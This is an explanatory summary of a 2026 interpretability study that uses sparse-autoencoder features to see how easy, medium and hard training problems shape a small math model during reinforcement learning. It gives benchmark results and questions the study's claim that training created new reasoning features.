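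*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracked features during reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics problems grouped by how often the model solved them in eight attempts before this training. It had solved the easy problems every time, the medium problems sometimes, and the hard problems never. The researchers trained a temporal SAE with 24,576 features on layer 16 of a model trained on all the problems. They froze this SAE and used it to track each feature's ReasonScore in the other models and at earlier points in training.

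| Training problems | Features whose score rose only in this group | Average accuracy on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.9% |
| Easy | 5 | 33.6% |
| Medium | 4 | 38.1% |
| Hard | 35 | 31.9% |

Training on hard problems produced by far the most emerging features but almost no gain in accuracy. It also weakened the largest number of existing features, while training on medium problems strengthened the largest number and weakened relatively few. Some of the features that hard problems strengthened respond to LaTeX subscripts or to the letters that label points in geometry. A rising ReasonScore is therefore a poor sign that a model has learned to reason better.

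The study also identifies 13 features whose scores rose from near zero during training on all the problems, and concludes that reinforcement learning created them instead of strengthening existing ones. The scores cannot establish this, because a feature that is equally active around reasoning words and elsewhere also scores about zero, and the first measurement was taken after two training steps, not on the base model. One of the 13 responds to the phrase "The final answer is", which the base model could probably represent already. The study describes three others in detail, which respond to breaking down a problem, writing equations and announcing the next action. None of these four features concerns doubt, checking or a change of approach.
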